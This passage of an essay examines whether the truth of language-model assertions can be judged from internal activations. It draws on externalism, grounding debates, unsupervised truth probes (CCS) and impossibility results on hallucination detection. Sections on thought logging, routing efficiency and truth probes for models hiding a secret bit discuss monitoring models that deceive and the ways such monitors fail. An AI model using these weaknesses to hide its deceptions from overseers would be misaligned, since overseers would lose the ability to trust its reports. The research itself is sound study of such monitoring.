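In the case of the two models, the meaning of "open" can differ between the two countries. Suppose road authorities in the second country call a bridge open whenever ambulances may cross it, and no training text in either country describes a bridge that only ambulances may cross. On a day when both bridges carry only ambulances, "the bridge is open" is false in the first country and true in the second.

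Let s stand for a model's internal states, e for the history and surroundings that connect its words to things, and w for the remaining facts. Then

content = C(s, e)

truth = T(content, w)

The cracked cable in the original example changes the state of the world (w) but not the content of the assertion (C). The second bridge and the second meaning of "open" change the environment that helps determine that content (e). An opponent of externalism can try to show that e makes no difference, so that C depends only on the model's internal state (s). That would be a substantial result about meaning, but the truth of an assertion about a bridge would still depend on the state of the world, w.

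### Inheriting reference from training text

All this assumes that a model's words refer. Many people doubt it, because a model trained on text has never seen a bridge or tasted water. Mandelkern and Linzen respond to this doubt by comparing two cases. In the first, ants crossing the sand at a picnic happen to trace the shapes "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, a logic student named Luke texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved the theorem.

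Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano even if everything Luke knows about Peano comes from one mistaken sentence in an article, and that sentence actually describes Gödel. So reference doesn't require true beliefs about a thing, experience of it, or the ability to tell it apart from other things. Putnam similarly argued that people who can't tell elms from beeches still refer to elms when they say "elm", partly because they defer to people who know trees. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Luke, unlike the ants, manages to refer to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano.

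A language model trained on the same article has the same textual link to Peano. Skeptics point out that a model receives only strings of symbols, and that the form of a symbol doesn't determine what it stands for. Mandelkern and Linzen agree about form, but they argue that the strings in training text also have histories, and that a speaker can benefit from a word's history without having access to it. They leave open whether a model counts as a member of the community. They think its ordinary-looking use of language is evidence that it does, but they don't claim to have settled the matter. They also accept that a model may belong to many communities at once, which could leave some of its words without a definite referent. If the training text described five different Alder Bridges, for instance, the prompt would have to determine which one the name referred to.

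Using a name with its established reference might require an intention that models lack. In the 1970 lectures that made the historical account famous, Saul Kripke described a name as passing from speaker to speaker along a chain that starts when someone names the thing. He added that each new speaker must intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark doesn't have this intention, so their new use of the name refers to the aardvark and not to the emperor.

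Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that a model can inherit reference even if it has no mental states and therefore no intentions. He points out that Kripke's condition might require an intention to follow earlier speakers, or only the absence of an intention to depart from them, as someone does when naming a pet aardvark "Napoleon". The condition might also apply when a speaker first picks up a name or each time the speaker uses it. A system without intentions meets the weaker requirement, but so does a random letter generator, and Koch denies that "Kripke was a philosopher" would mean anything if such a generator produced it by chance. The difference must come from training, which makes a model's use of a name follow the use in its training text. Koch holds that this kind of training can preserve reference.

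Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a word's history explains less about its reference than it seems to. To explain why one thing happened rather than another, we have to cite a difference between the two. For example, only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, and only about one in ten of them do. John's untreated syphilis therefore explains why he got paresis and two uninfected friends did not, but not why he got it and another untreated patient did not. Similarly, history can explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, since no XYZ was ever around, but not why it refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, since oxygen was present in every sample of water that anyone ever named or discussed.

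Appealing to experts doesn't solve this problem, because chemists also ask for a glass of water that is far from pure, and even in the laboratory their standards for what counts as water vary with the experiment. We would have to say which of their uses everyone else defers to, and Ostertag doubts that anyone can do that without mentioning speakers' beliefs and intentions. He accepts that models' words could refer if models have the right intentions or if reference doesn't require deference, but he doubts that either condition holds.

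The objection is convincing against the view that history alone determines reference. The name "Alder Bridge" raises the same problem, since the bridge's deck and cables were present whenever anyone used the name. But a model, like a person, uses "water" and "oxygen" very differently. It will complete "a molecule of water contains one atom of" with "oxygen", and it will describe water, but not oxygen, as a drink. If that pattern of use helps determine which of the candidates left open by history a word refers to, reference depends on both s and e. An interpreter would then need to know e as well as have a recording of s.

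### Outputs without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue against all such proposals in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They claim that words have literal meanings on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models lack these intentions, so their outputs have no meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye draw most of their support for the first premise from sentences with several readings. Suppose Sita sees something caught in a window, takes it for an animal and says "a bat is stuck in the window". It is in fact a cricket bat, as everyone else in the room can see. Her listeners will naturally take her to be talking about sports equipment, and on that reading she is right. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge what she said false, because she meant the animal. They find the same dependence on intentions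 in pronouns and in words like "tall". A boy of 130 cm is tall for a five-year-old but short for a human being, so "Malik is quite tall" has no definite meaning until the speaker has one comparison in mind.

They then extend the point to every word. A string of letters could mean anything under some convention, and speakers' intentions help determine which convention applies. For example, "boot" means a kind of footwear in Canada, but in Britain it can also mean the back of a car.

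Earlier words in a text change a model's vector for "bat", so its internal states can distinguish the animal from the piece of sports equipment. A model that writes "a bat is stuck in the window" may therefore be in a state that leads it to recommend an animal rescue service next. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that the way models are trained and process information rules out the attitudes that meaning requires. A critic could reply that such a state plays the same role as an intention, even if we don't call it one, at least in selecting between two established meanings. The state would still need some connection to animals, which is a further problem.

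Some who consider a model's output meaningless accept that people can still acquire true beliefs, and even knowledge, from it. A driver who reads in the output that the Alder Bridge is open comes to believe it, and the belief is true if the bridge is open. If they are right, we should assess the driver's belief for truth rather than the model's sentence. A recording of the model's internal states would then be even less informative, because the content of the belief would depend on the reader.

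### Functions acquired in training

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) starts from an older puzzle by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. In it, someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more symbols, never to the things they refer to, such as a dog or a river. A language model computes with vectors where older AI programs used symbols, but it seems just as unable to connect them to the world.

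The word "grounding" has several meanings in this debate. It can mean linking a word to sensory images, to other words, to shared understanding in a conversation or to a database. Each of these links connects one representation with another, so none of them explains how words refer to things. Only referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it is about, would explain that.

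Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions for an internal state to represent something from theories of how brain states represent things. The state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. It must also have the function of carrying that information, and functions come from a history of selection. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood kept earlier creatures with hearts alive. Certain cells in the visual cortex represent edges because they respond to edges and evolution preserved them for doing so.

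They argue that language models can meet the first condition indirectly. People wrote the training text, and their dealings with the world shaped what they wrote. Most people have learned about enriched uranium only from others, yet their thoughts are about uranium. For the second condition, they rely mainly on later rounds of training, which favor answers that human judges prefer. If the judges always prefer the more accurate answer, internal states that help the model be accurate will survive this process because of the information they carry about the world.

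The judges, however, can reward only what they believe is accurate. If they share a mistake, training will preserve states that fit the mistake. One could say that these states have the function of tracking the truth and fail at it, or that their function is to track what judges accept. The two descriptions agree wherever the judges are right, much as "true" and "commonly believed" apply to the same statements among Marks and Tegmark's simple ones.

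Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't help anyone judge truth from internal states alone. On this theory, a state counts as a representation only if it can be wrong. An edge-detecting cell still represents an edge when an optical illusion triggers it and no edge is there. Similarly, a model's state could be about the Alder Bridge and have the function of tracking its condition, yet still represent the bridge as open on the day of the cracked cable.

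Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, denies that training can establish reference in this way. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so evolution tests its fly-detecting cells against actual flies, whereas training tests a model against text and people's opinions of text. Those people are in contact with the world, but the model is connected to it only through them. Cojocariu also objects that Coelho Mollo and Millière treat a remote cause as if it were an ongoing connection. The frog's cells stop responding when the fly leaves, but no actual fire has ever controlled a model's state in that way.

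Cojocariu illustrates this with a group of settlers who take a model from Earth to Mars. For the settlers, "outside" soon means a lethal near-vacuum, and the meaning of "heavy" changes with the lower gravity. The model still advises them to step outside for some fresh air, and will keep doing so until someone trains it on text the settlers have written.

The story shows that a model's information goes out of date, which Reynolds described as a lack of live answerability. It is less clear that it shows a lack of reference. A letter from a relative on Earth might contain the same bad advice, and the letter would certainly be about something. The advice is bad either because "outside" refers to the surface of Mars or because it still refers to Earth, where the settlers aren't, and in both cases the word refers to something.

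Cojocariu also compares a photograph of a cat with a generated image that looks the same but has no causal link to a cat. Cojocariu thinks that neither image refers to a cat, and that grounding requires an organism's own experience of the world. But most people would say that the photograph is *of* a particular cat, and that it would be of a different cat if the photographer had used that cat's twin. On that view, the comparison supports externalism, because the two images differ only in their histories.

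### What the Othello experiments add

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that text prediction alone can sometimes give internal states a function of this kind. Their example is a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained on records of the board game Othello. Each record lists only the squares where the players placed their tiles, such as f5, d6, c3. The records don't state that there is a board, or that a move can turn over tiles already on it.

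The researchers then successfully trained probes to read the board from the network's activations, for example whether there was a black tile on e4. The probes might have been picking up a correlation that the network doesn't use, so the researchers also altered the activations until the probe reported a white tile on e4. The network then chose moves that suited a white tile there. Chalmers regards this second result as the stronger evidence that the network represents the board, because the state carries the information and later processing also uses it.

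Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear probe decodes the board much better if its labels mark each tile as the current player's or the opponent's rather than as black or white. This fits Coelho Mollo and Millière's warning that what a model represents may not match human concepts, because its training differs so much from human learning.

A Twin Earth version of the experiment shows why the choice of labels matters. In standard Othello, black moves first. If players in another country swapped the two colors throughout, their game records would look exactly like ours, and a network trained on them could have exactly the same weights. But the activation pattern that goes with a black tile on e4 here would go with a white tile on e4 there, and nothing in the network would determine which color the pattern stands for. The labels found by Nanda and colleagues would be right in both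 countries, because they depend only on whose turn it is.

Othello is also an unusually favorable case for judging truth from internal states. The rules and the list of moves determine the position of every tile, so a network that has processed the list has all the information it needs, whereas no list of earlier facts determines whether the Alder Bridge is open at noon. Even in Othello, if the scorekeeper writes e6 for a move played on f6, the network's internal board will match the record and not the board on the table.

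### Meaning from the inside

Some philosophers think meaning comes mainly from relations within a system. On a conceptual-role account, a concept gets its meaning from the inferences it takes part in. To grasp "and" is to infer "A" from "A and B", and to grasp "larger" is partly to know that if one thing is larger than another, the second is not larger than the first. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models could have meaning of this kind, since they learn relations between words better than anything else.

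The appeal to inferential role works well for logic, as Coelho Mollo and Millière accept. It works less well for "water", because speakers on Earth and Twin Earth draw the same inferences with the word but refer to different liquids. A defender can reply that role was meant to fix only the part of meaning that the two speakers share, not reference. But the truth of a sentence depends on what its words refer to.

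Another proposal is that a system represents whatever its internal structure resembles. A map represents a town because its marks are arranged like the streets, and a model's vectors may likewise preserve the relations among a set of cities or colors. Anders Søgaard has argued from evidence of such matches that language models represent the world.

However, resemblance is easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that any collection with enough members has some relations that match a given structure. A useful account must therefore specify which relations count, which usually means appealing to causes or history again. The two Alder Bridges are a simple example of the problem. Accurate texts that match word for word describe the same arrangement of bridge, river and roads, so whatever structure a model extracts from its text fits both places equally well.

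The philosopher Jakub Mácha goes further than these critics and claims that language models have no internal propositions. If so, only the sentence a model prints could be true or false, and a probe would measure a cause or correlate of that sentence.

Evidence that a model represents concepts is not evidence against this claim, because a concept on its own is not a statement. Researchers at Anthropic, for example, found a pattern inside one of the Claude models that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Chalmers notes that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Feng and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence. Their method finds the names and countries represented in a model's activations, detects which name the model has tied to which country, and then assembles statements such as "Greg lives in Italy".

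Some models appear to combine concepts into something like a proposition, at least in simple texts. The combination need not resemble a sentence. Chalmers counts map-like representations too, because a map rules out some ways the world could be, so it can be accurate or inaccurate. Even if Mácha is right that a model contains nothing like a stored sentence, the model's states could still be accurate or inaccurate.

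### Interpreting a model if externalism is true

Chalmers proposes that researchers work toward "thought logging", a running record of what an AI system believes, wants and supposes. An entry might read: *judges, with probability 0.98, that the Alder Bridge is open at noon*. Externalism is an obstacle, because two systems with the same activations could need different entries. Chalmers suggests three ways to deal with it.

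One option is to give the interpreter facts about the environment as well as the recording. For the two models, the interpreter would need to know which country's text each company used, which is much less than knowing whether the cable has cracked. With that history, the interpreter can tell which bridge an assertion is about, but would still have to find out whether that bridge is open. Chalmers mentions that, in practice, researchers may not know in advance which environmental facts matter and that some of those facts may be unavailable.

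The second way is to settle for narrow content, the part of a state's content that depends only on what is inside the system. Chalmers believes that all mental states have some, but many externalists doubt it. One way to make the idea precise is to treat narrow content as a rule that takes a setting and returns a condition. For both models, the rule would be roughly that the bridge people called "the Alder Bridge" in the text this system learned from is open at noon on 14 November 2026. This shared rule returns different conditions because the models' settings differ.

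| Source of the training text | First bridge open, second closed | First bridge closed, second open |
|---|---|---|
| First country | True | False |
| Second country | False | True |

Someone who knows only the narrow content knows every entry in the table but not which one applies. To find that entry, they must also know the model's history, which determines the row, and the facts about the bridges, which determine the column.

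Narrow content is still enough to judge some assertions. "The bridge is open or it is not" is true in all four cells. If a model asserts in one answer that the bridge is open at noon and in another that it is closed at noon, and means the same bridge both times, an interpreter can conclude from the narrow contents that one answer is false, but has to check the bridge to find out which. Narrow content is also the right thing to study for predicting behavior, since the two models will respond to every prompt in the same way.

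Chalmers's third way uses environmental facts where they are available and nearly narrow descriptions elsewhere. For example, the log might contain "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". This substitution usually loses little when explaining what a system does, but to judge truth, someone still has to find out where "here" is and what the liquid is like.

### Davidson on why beliefs are mostly true

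Donald Davidson argued in 1983, from a view related to externalism, that anyone who has beliefs must have mostly true ones. If this applied to language models, the fact that a model has beliefs about the world would be some reason to think its assertions are true.

Davidson started from what he called radical interpretation, in which an interpreter meets a speaker of an unknown language and knows nothing about what the speaker believes or means. A sentence that the speaker accepts whenever it rains might mean "it is raining", or it might mean "it is dry" if the speaker is always wrong about the weather. The interpreter can't start without assuming that the speaker is usually right about obvious things, which philosophers call the principle of charity. Chalmers contrasts this interpreter, who has only behavior to go on, with the one in David Lewis's version of the problem, who knows every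 physical fact about the speaker. An engineer with a full recording of a model is closer to Lewis's interpreter.

Charity by itself only makes speaker and interpreter agree, and both could be wrong. Davidson therefore imagined an interpreter who knows everything. This interpreter would also have to find that the speaker mostly agrees with them, so most of the speaker's beliefs would have to be true. He also argued more directly that, in the simplest cases, a belief is about whatever regularly causes it. Someone whose "rain" beliefs were always caused by rain could hardly be wrong about rain most of the time.

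Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton objected in 1985 that the all-knowing interpreter is imaginary. Even if such a being would find our beliefs mostly true, it doesn't follow that they are mostly true in a world without it. The argument from causes avoids this objection but is awkward to apply to a language model. The regular causes of a model's states are pieces of text, so on Davidson's principle its beliefs might be about text. To conclude that they are about bridges, we would have to trace the causes further back to the people who wrote the text, as Mandelkern and Linzen do.

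Even if the argument applies, it isn't a way of judging from internal states alone, because the interpreter has to observe what in the world prompts the speaker to accept a sentence. It also supports only a claim about beliefs in general. According to the argument, a model that is wrong about the Alder Bridge must be right about many other things, such as that bridges cross things, that vehicles use them and that noon comes before evening. Without such beliefs, it wouldn't be thinking about a bridge. But people rarely ask a model about these things. If 9,900 of a model's 10,000 beliefs were true, all forty answers a user got in a week could still come from the 100 false ones.

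Davidson thought that if most of a thinker's beliefs are true, any single belief that fits well with the rest can be presumed true. The model's belief that the Alder Bridge is open fits well with everything else it has learned, so the presumption applies to it, just as strongly on the day of the cracked cable as on any other day.

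## What can be proved about detectors that read only internal states

The day of the cracked cable is an extreme case because no trace of the closure reaches the model. Often the training text or the prompt contains some hint about the fact, and information theory then sets an upper limit on what a detector can learn about the fact from the activations.

### A limit set by the training data and the prompt

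Let V be the truth value of an assertion, X the training data and the prompt together, and A the activations. The mutual information I(V; A) is the number of bits by which learning A reduces uncertainty about V, on average. It is zero if A is no help, and it is never negative. We can split the information that X and A jointly carry about V in two ways:

I(V; X, A) = I(V; X) + I(V; A | X)

I(V; X, A) = I(V; A) + I(V; X | A)

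The term I(V; A | X) is what the activations add for someone who already has the training data and the prompt. It is zero, because the computer produces the activations from those two and some random numbers, such as the starting weights, that have nothing to do with the bridge. The term I(V; X | A) is at least zero, like all mutual information. Since both lines have the same left-hand side,

I(V; A) ≤ I(V; X).

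Mathematicians call this the data-processing inequality.

Suppose the Alder Bridge is closed on one day in ten, at random, and everyone knows this. The uncertainty about a given day is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. If neither the training text nor the prompt has any information about that day, I(V; X) is zero, so I(V; A) is zero too. A detector that reads the activations then judges "the bridge is open" true with a probability q that can't depend on whether the bridge is open. It is right with probability 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q, which is highest at q = 1, where it equals 90%. Always answering "open" without reading the activations is just as accurate, and the detector's AUROC is 0.5.

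If a notice in the prompt announces half of all closures and never gives a false alarm, X carries about 0.19 bits. A detector could then be right on 95 days in 100, missing only the unannounced closures. Improving the model or the probe could not raise that figure.

The activations can still inform someone who doesn't know how often the bridge closes. Suppose a user knows only that half the bridges in the region are open nine days in ten and the other half one day in ten. That user would give the Alder Bridge a 50% chance of being open. If the training text shows that the bridge is one of those open nine days in ten, and the activations reflect this, reading them raises the user's estimate to 90%.

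The derivation assumes that the truth can affect the activations only through the training data and the prompt. That assumption fails for "This answer has fewer than twenty words", because its truth depends on what the model computes. A supervised probe also gets outside information from its labels, so X has to include those labels when the inequality is applied to the probe's score. The inequality is trivial for theorems, because their truth value never varies and both sides are therefore zero, however hard the proof is.

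Mutual information also ignores how much computation it takes to extract information. Nobody can read a model's entire training text to check whether a statement is true, but the activations may hold some of the same information in a form that a linear probe can read in milliseconds.

A model's activations may also hold more information than its answer reveals. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) extends the chain by one step, from the activations A to the answer Y, so that I(V; Y) ≤ I(V; A). It calls the ratio I(V; Y) / I(V; A) "routing efficiency". When this ratio is far below 1, the model gives a wrong answer although its activations encode the right one, which a probe can still find.

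### Searching for truth through consistency

To find that information, researchers usually train a probe on labeled statements. But human labels contain human mistakes, and people can't label answers that they are unable to check. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. It works as follows:

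1. Take a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Run both texts through the model and save the activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text, so that the probe can't simply tell the two words apart.
4. Train a linear probe that scores the "Yes" text p₊ and the "No" text p₋, each between 0 and 1, to minimize the following loss, averaged over all the questions:

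loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]²

The consistency term on the left is zero when the two scores add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by scoring everything 0.5, so the confidence term on the right penalizes pairs in which neither score is close to zero. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. If the probe calls both answers true by scoring each 0.9, the loss is 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45.

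Burns and colleagues trained their probe, CCS, without labels saying which statements were true. It answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after a correction for their bias toward one answer, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also placed a series of wrongly answered questions before the prompt to make the models give more wrong answers. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy on the same model's activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

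However, the loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each test both ways and kept the higher accuracy, which requires knowing some correct answers. (They also describe a way to settle the matter by using conjunctions. "Cats are mammals and cats are fish" is false, but with the labels reversed it would have a false part and still count as true.)

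Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study the general form of this problem in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*. A learner is given pairs of items and told that exactly one item in each pair is positive, but not which one. Any rule for classifying the items fits the same pairs as its exact opposite, so if both rules are possible, no amount of this data can distinguish them.

Outside knowledge sometimes helps. If the learner knows that exactly one statement in a large collection is false, every pair must contain it, so two different pairs are enough to identify it.

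### Why any feature can pass the test

A possible reversal turns out to be the smaller problem. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that probes for completely arbitrary features can minimize the CCS loss. Let g be any yes-or-no feature of a question, for instance g = 1 if the question has an even number of words and g = 0 if it has an odd number. Define a probe by p₊ = g and p₋ = 1 − g. Its loss on any question is

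[g − (1 − (1 − g))]² + [min(g, 1 − g)]² = 0 + 0 = 0,

since one of g and 1 − g is always zero. No probe can do better than zero. This one counts words, and its answer to "Are cats mammals?" is no, because the question has three of them.

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem for scores in between. Start with any probe and any set of verdicts you would like it to give. Wherever its present verdict differs from the desired one, replace both scores by one minus themselves, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The new probe gives the desired verdicts at the same loss. (This holds for a corrected confidence term. The original slightly favors low scores for no good reason.)

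Li and colleagues note that pairs constrain one another only if they are linked by shared items. For example, if A and B have opposite labels, and B and C do too, then A and C have the same label. Contrast pairs for separate questions share no items, so the labels in one pair can be swapped without affecting the others. Consistency alone therefore allows 2⁶⁰⁰ sets of verdicts on the 600 questions that Burns and colleagues used for training on most datasets.

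The theorems show that these probes exist, but not that a linear probe can compute the feature in question or that training would find it. Both depend on the model, the prompt and the training procedure, so Farquhar and colleagues tested what training finds. They asked Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. They trained 50 probes from different random starting points. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and a substantial number of them sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

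In a more realistic version, each prompt included a randomly assigned opinion from a character called Alice ("Alice thinks it is positive"). The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's tone. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes might only have detected whether the last word of the prompt matched the word in Alice's sentence.

Another experiment avoids this weakness. A model had to name the topic of a text after seeing examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, avoided the answer "company" even when it was correct. On texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give, though these probes did well on other topics. Two simpler methods that ignore consistency stayed accurate on the company texts.

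T5-FLAN-XXL, which had extra training in following instructions, was less affected by the random words, and its probes tracked Alice's opinion only when the prompt repeated it several times. Probes trained with labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the correct answers, but the unsupervised methods had found whatever feature was most prominent.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) similarly attributes much of the variation in CCS's accuracy to datasets whose pairs don't isolate a single feature. Building pairs that differ only in truth requires knowing what truth is and what tends to accompany it, even if no one labels them.

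### Coherence as a test of truth

CCS uses one of the weakest forms of coherence as a test of truth, consistency between a statement and its negation. This test can rule out a set of verdicts, but it can't identify the correct set among the many that pass.

A stricter test that also required the verdicts to respect conjunctions and simple inferences would probably reject words like "Banana". It might not reject Alice's opinions, because a mistaken person's beliefs can be about as coherent as anyone else's. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a model trained on internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and that each of these sets of beliefs could pass a consistency test. This is a practical form of Russell's objection to coherence theories, though it is a conjecture about future methods, not a theorem.

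Later methods require more than consistency and work much better. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a search for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained with this method, without human labels, performed about as well as a version trained with human supervision.

This success doesn't contradict the theorems, because the method also draws on the model's own predictions. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), such methods succeed when the pretrained model already approximates the process that generated the data well. Optimizing for coherence can correct occasional errors in a model trained on accurate records of the Alder Bridge, but if the records were invented, it would make the model's answers agree better with the invention. We need to know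 something about the training text to tell which case we have.

### A sentence about the probe

A probe could not be right about every sentence, even if it had all the information it needed and its designers had somehow singled out truth from every other feature. Abel Jansma derives this from Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth.

Weaver (2025), in *Truth and meaningfulness*, states the theorem in general form: no consistent formal system with a minimum of expressive power can contain a truth predicate for its own sentences. Salehi (2020), in *Tarski's Undefinability Theorem and Diagonal Lemma*, gives a short proof for arithmetic. Logicians assign a number to every sentence of arithmetic, so that formulas about numbers can describe sentences. Write #S for the number of the sentence S. The proof runs:

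1. Suppose some formula True(x) picks out exactly the numbers of the true sentences. Then, for every sentence S, True(#S) holds if and only if S.
2. For any formula, there is a sentence that holds if and only if the formula applies to that sentence's own number. (Logicians call this the diagonal lemma.)
3. Applied to "not True(x)", the lemma gives a sentence L that holds if and only if True(#L) does not.
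4. But by step 1, True(#L) holds if and only if L does. So L holds if and only if it doesn't, which is a contradiction, and no such formula exists.

Jansma, in *Truth is not a direction*, puts the probe in place of the formula. English can describe the probe and its outputs, so we can give it this sentence: "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." There are two possible results:

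- The probe scores the sentence false. Then the score is as described, so the sentence is true and the probe has made an error.
- The probe scores the sentence true. Then the score is not as described, so the sentence is false and the probe has again made an error.

This is a paradox, as Jansma calls it, only if the probe is assumed to be always right. An actual probe's score is a fact about a computer program. If the program prints "false", the sentence is true, and anyone who looks at the screen can see that, but the probe itself can't classify the sentence correctly.

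The argument also does not depend on the probe reading internal states. A fact-checker who has an excellent library and must mark every sentence true or false will also mark "The fact-checker will mark this sentence false" incorrectly. A detector that may decline to answer can avoid errors on such sentences, but only by leaving some of them undecided.

Truth scores between 0 and 1 resolve some paradoxical sentences but not others. If "this sentence is not true" has truth value x, it should also have the value 1 − x, and x = 0.5 satisfies both. But no score works for "this sentence has a truth score less than 0.5". If its score is below 0.5, it is true and should score 1, and if its score is 0.5 or more, it is false and should score 0. Jansma concludes that graded truth works only if we ban sharp statements about scores. That is a serious restriction, since anyone who acts on a probe's score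 has to set a threshold.

Jansma also tried the argument on a small scale with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. A probe trained on 120 labeled sentences classified 94% of 36 new ones correctly, with an AUROC of 0.98, and its only errors were on arithmetic, such as "five times seven is thirty-five". On sentences about the probe's own score, the results were scattered. The probe scored "This sentence is written in English" accurately, so self-reference alone was not the problem. The proof does not depend on the scatter, because a confident and steady score would have been just as wrong.

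The proof produces an error only for sentences whose truth depends on the probe's verdict about them. Whether the Alder Bridge is open doesn't depend on any probe, so Tarski's theorem doesn't prevent a probe from being right about every ordinary factual sentence, including those about bridges, cities and chemical elements. If a probe gets such a sentence wrong, the reason is missing information or a wrongly chosen feature.

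### Learning from true examples only

CCS used no labels. A developer could more easily collect statements known to be true, for example from a reliable encyclopedia, and train a detector on those. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask when that could work in principle.

One formal setup starts with a list of possible worlds, each defined as the set of statements that are true in it. One of these worlds is the actual one, but the detector isn't told which. It receives the true statements one at a time, in any order, and every true statement eventually appears. It can check whether a given statement belongs to a given world on the list, and whether the language model would produce it. After each example, the detector guesses whether the model hallucinates, meaning that the model would produce at least one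 false statement. The detector succeeds if all its guesses are correct from some point on, even if nobody can tell when that point has come.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that a successful detector exists exactly when a learner could identify the actual world from the same examples. If a learner can do this, the detector only has to compare the model's statements with that world. Conversely, a learner that has a hallucination detector can use it, together with the examples, to eliminate the wrong candidate worlds. The learner rejects a candidate that lacks some true statement when that statement appears among the examples. True examples never contradict a candidate that contains all the truths and some falsehoods, but the learner can reject it because the detector will eventually report that a model asserting everything in it hallucinates.

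Computer scientists have studied the learner's task since E. Mark Gold introduced it in 1967 as a model of how children learn a language from hearing correct sentences. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) calls Gold's results "drastically negative".

The example of the Alder Bridge shows how detection can fail. Suppose the statements are "the bridge opens on day 1", "the bridge opens on day 2" and so on forever. In one possible world the bridge opens every day, and in each of the others it opens daily for a while and then closes for good. The model asserts all the statements, so it hallucinates in every world except the first.

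We first show the detector "opens on day 1" over and over. The bridge might close for good after day 1, so the detector must eventually report a hallucination. When it does, we add "opens on day 2" to the examples and repeat both until it reports a hallucination again, then add day 3, and so on. If the detector ever stops making these reports, we add no more days, and it is wrong about the world in which the bridge closes after the last day shown. If it always makes another report, the examples eventually include every day. The bridge then never closes and the model never hallucinates, but the detector keeps reporting that it does. Reading the activations would not help, since the model is the same in all these worlds.

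Karbasi and colleagues use a different illustration, in which each world consists of the multiples of some number, and they mistakenly state that no detector exists for it. The greatest common divisor of the examples soon equals that number, which identifies the world, so a detector exists by their own theorem.

Detection becomes possible for every such list of worlds if the detector receives every statement, true or false, with a correct label. Whenever a false statement appears, the detector checks whether the model would produce it. It reports no hallucination until it finds a false statement that the model would produce, and reports one from then on. A model that hallucinates produces at least one false statement, and the detector will receive that statement with its label after finitely many steps, though this may take a very long time. The detector relies entirely on the labels to tell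 which statements are false. The theorem also concerns the model's output as a whole, so it doesn't help judge a single assertion about a bridge before the decisive label arrives.

Both theorems assume correct examples, unlimited computing power and a model that works without prompts. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples a detector needs and what happens if some labels are wrong. They also suggest the easier goal of detecting only whether the rate of hallucinations exceeds some threshold.

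The impossibility result also assumes that a detector can't tell from true examples which statements are false. In the bridge example, no statement reports a closure. If "the bridge is closed on day 6" were on the list of possible statements, it would appear as a true example in the world where the bridge closes after day 5, and a detector could conclude that "opens on day 6" is false. In general, if every statement has a negation on the list and exactly one of the two is true in each world, no world's truths are a proper subset of another's. The condition for learning the actual world from true examples then always holds, so the impossibility result no longer applies.

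A developer who has true statements can often make false ones by negating them or changing a detail, such as saying that Baghdad is in China. False examples are harder to get when the falsehoods that matter are a model's own deceptions. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tests truth probes on models playing a game with a secret bit, and its remedy for a failing probe is to include labeled deceptive examples in the training set. The paper acknowledges that someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving may not have any such examples.

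## Experiments that read true and false statements from activations

The formal results don't rule out a probe that is right about ordinary factual sentences. Since 2023, researchers have tested many probes on such sentences, mostly by having a model read statements that people wrote and labeled as true or false. The model processes a statement such as "The city of Baghdad is in China" like any other text, without asserting it. These tests therefore measure what a model registers when it reads a statement, which is only indirect evidence about its own assertions.

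### Early probes

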